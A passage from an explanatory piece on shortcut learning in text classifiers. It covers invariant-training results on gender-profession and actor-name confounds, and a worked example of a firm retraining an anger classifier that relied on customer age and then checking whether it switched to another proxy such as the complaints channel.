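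They also tested a naturally occurring link between gender and profession in short biographies. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of people had the gender typical of their profession, and the researchers then reversed the link. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

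The method can't help if the link is equally strong in every environment, and the gains tended to be larger when the environments differed more. It works best if anger is equally common in each environment. In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model and trained only one layer on top of it. They warn that a larger model trained in full might satisfy the penalty without becoming more reliable. In earlier tests on naturally occurring environments, the method had no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

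### Testing the corrected model

After retraining, the firm should repeat its tests on messages it did not use for training or for choosing between remedies. If it compared ten equally good models on 50 messages from one group, the best result could be up to about 8 points too high by chance. Ideally, the final test messages would also come from a later period.

In the constructed example, a complete correction would make the model 85% accurate on every test set and in every group. Its scores would no longer predict age among calm messages, and both versions in each counterfactual pair would score the same. Real results won't be this clean, so the firm should decide in advance how large a remaining gap it will accept. If it trained on counterfactual pairs, it should test on pairs that people or a different language model wrote. It also needs the results for every group, because a correction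 can raise accuracy for one group by lowering it for another.

A model that relies more on a shortcut can still score higher on a pooled test set. Grunenwald and colleagues put actors' names in film reviews, linking Morgan Freeman to praise and Adam Sandler to criticism. They tested on a mixture of unedited reviews, reviews with a name that fitted the label and reviews with a misleading name. Ordinary training was more accurate than the invariant method with λ = 100 on the whole mixture (73.9% compared with 70.4%), but less accurate on reviews with a misleading name (57.4% compared with 67.1%).

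The corrected model may also have switched to another proxy, and none of these studies tested for that. Suppose that in the firm's original data, half of each group's messages came from the complaints line and half from the chat. To balance age and anger, the firm adds 400 calm messages from older customers, all from the chat, and 400 angry ones from younger customers, all from the complaints line. Age alone no longer predicts anger, but 72% of the angry messages now come from the complaints line, compared with 28% of the calm ones.

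If the text reveals both the channel and the speaker's age, a new model would give the channel a weight of 1.42 and age a weight of 0.78. Age matters again because, within each channel, older customers' messages are still angry more often than younger customers'. A calm-sounding message from an older customer on the complaints line would score 0.61, the same as before the correction.

A test set balanced only by age could miss this if its calm older messages came mostly from the chat. The firm should check the new training data for links between anger and every recorded variable, including combinations such as age and channel. It should also measure how well the new model's scores predict channel, product and message length among calm messages, and compare the results with those for the old model. If the new scores predict one of these variables better, the firm needs test messages that don't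 follow the link between that variable and anger. In this case, it would have to find calm messages that older customers sent to the complaints line. The new training data contain only 25 of these.
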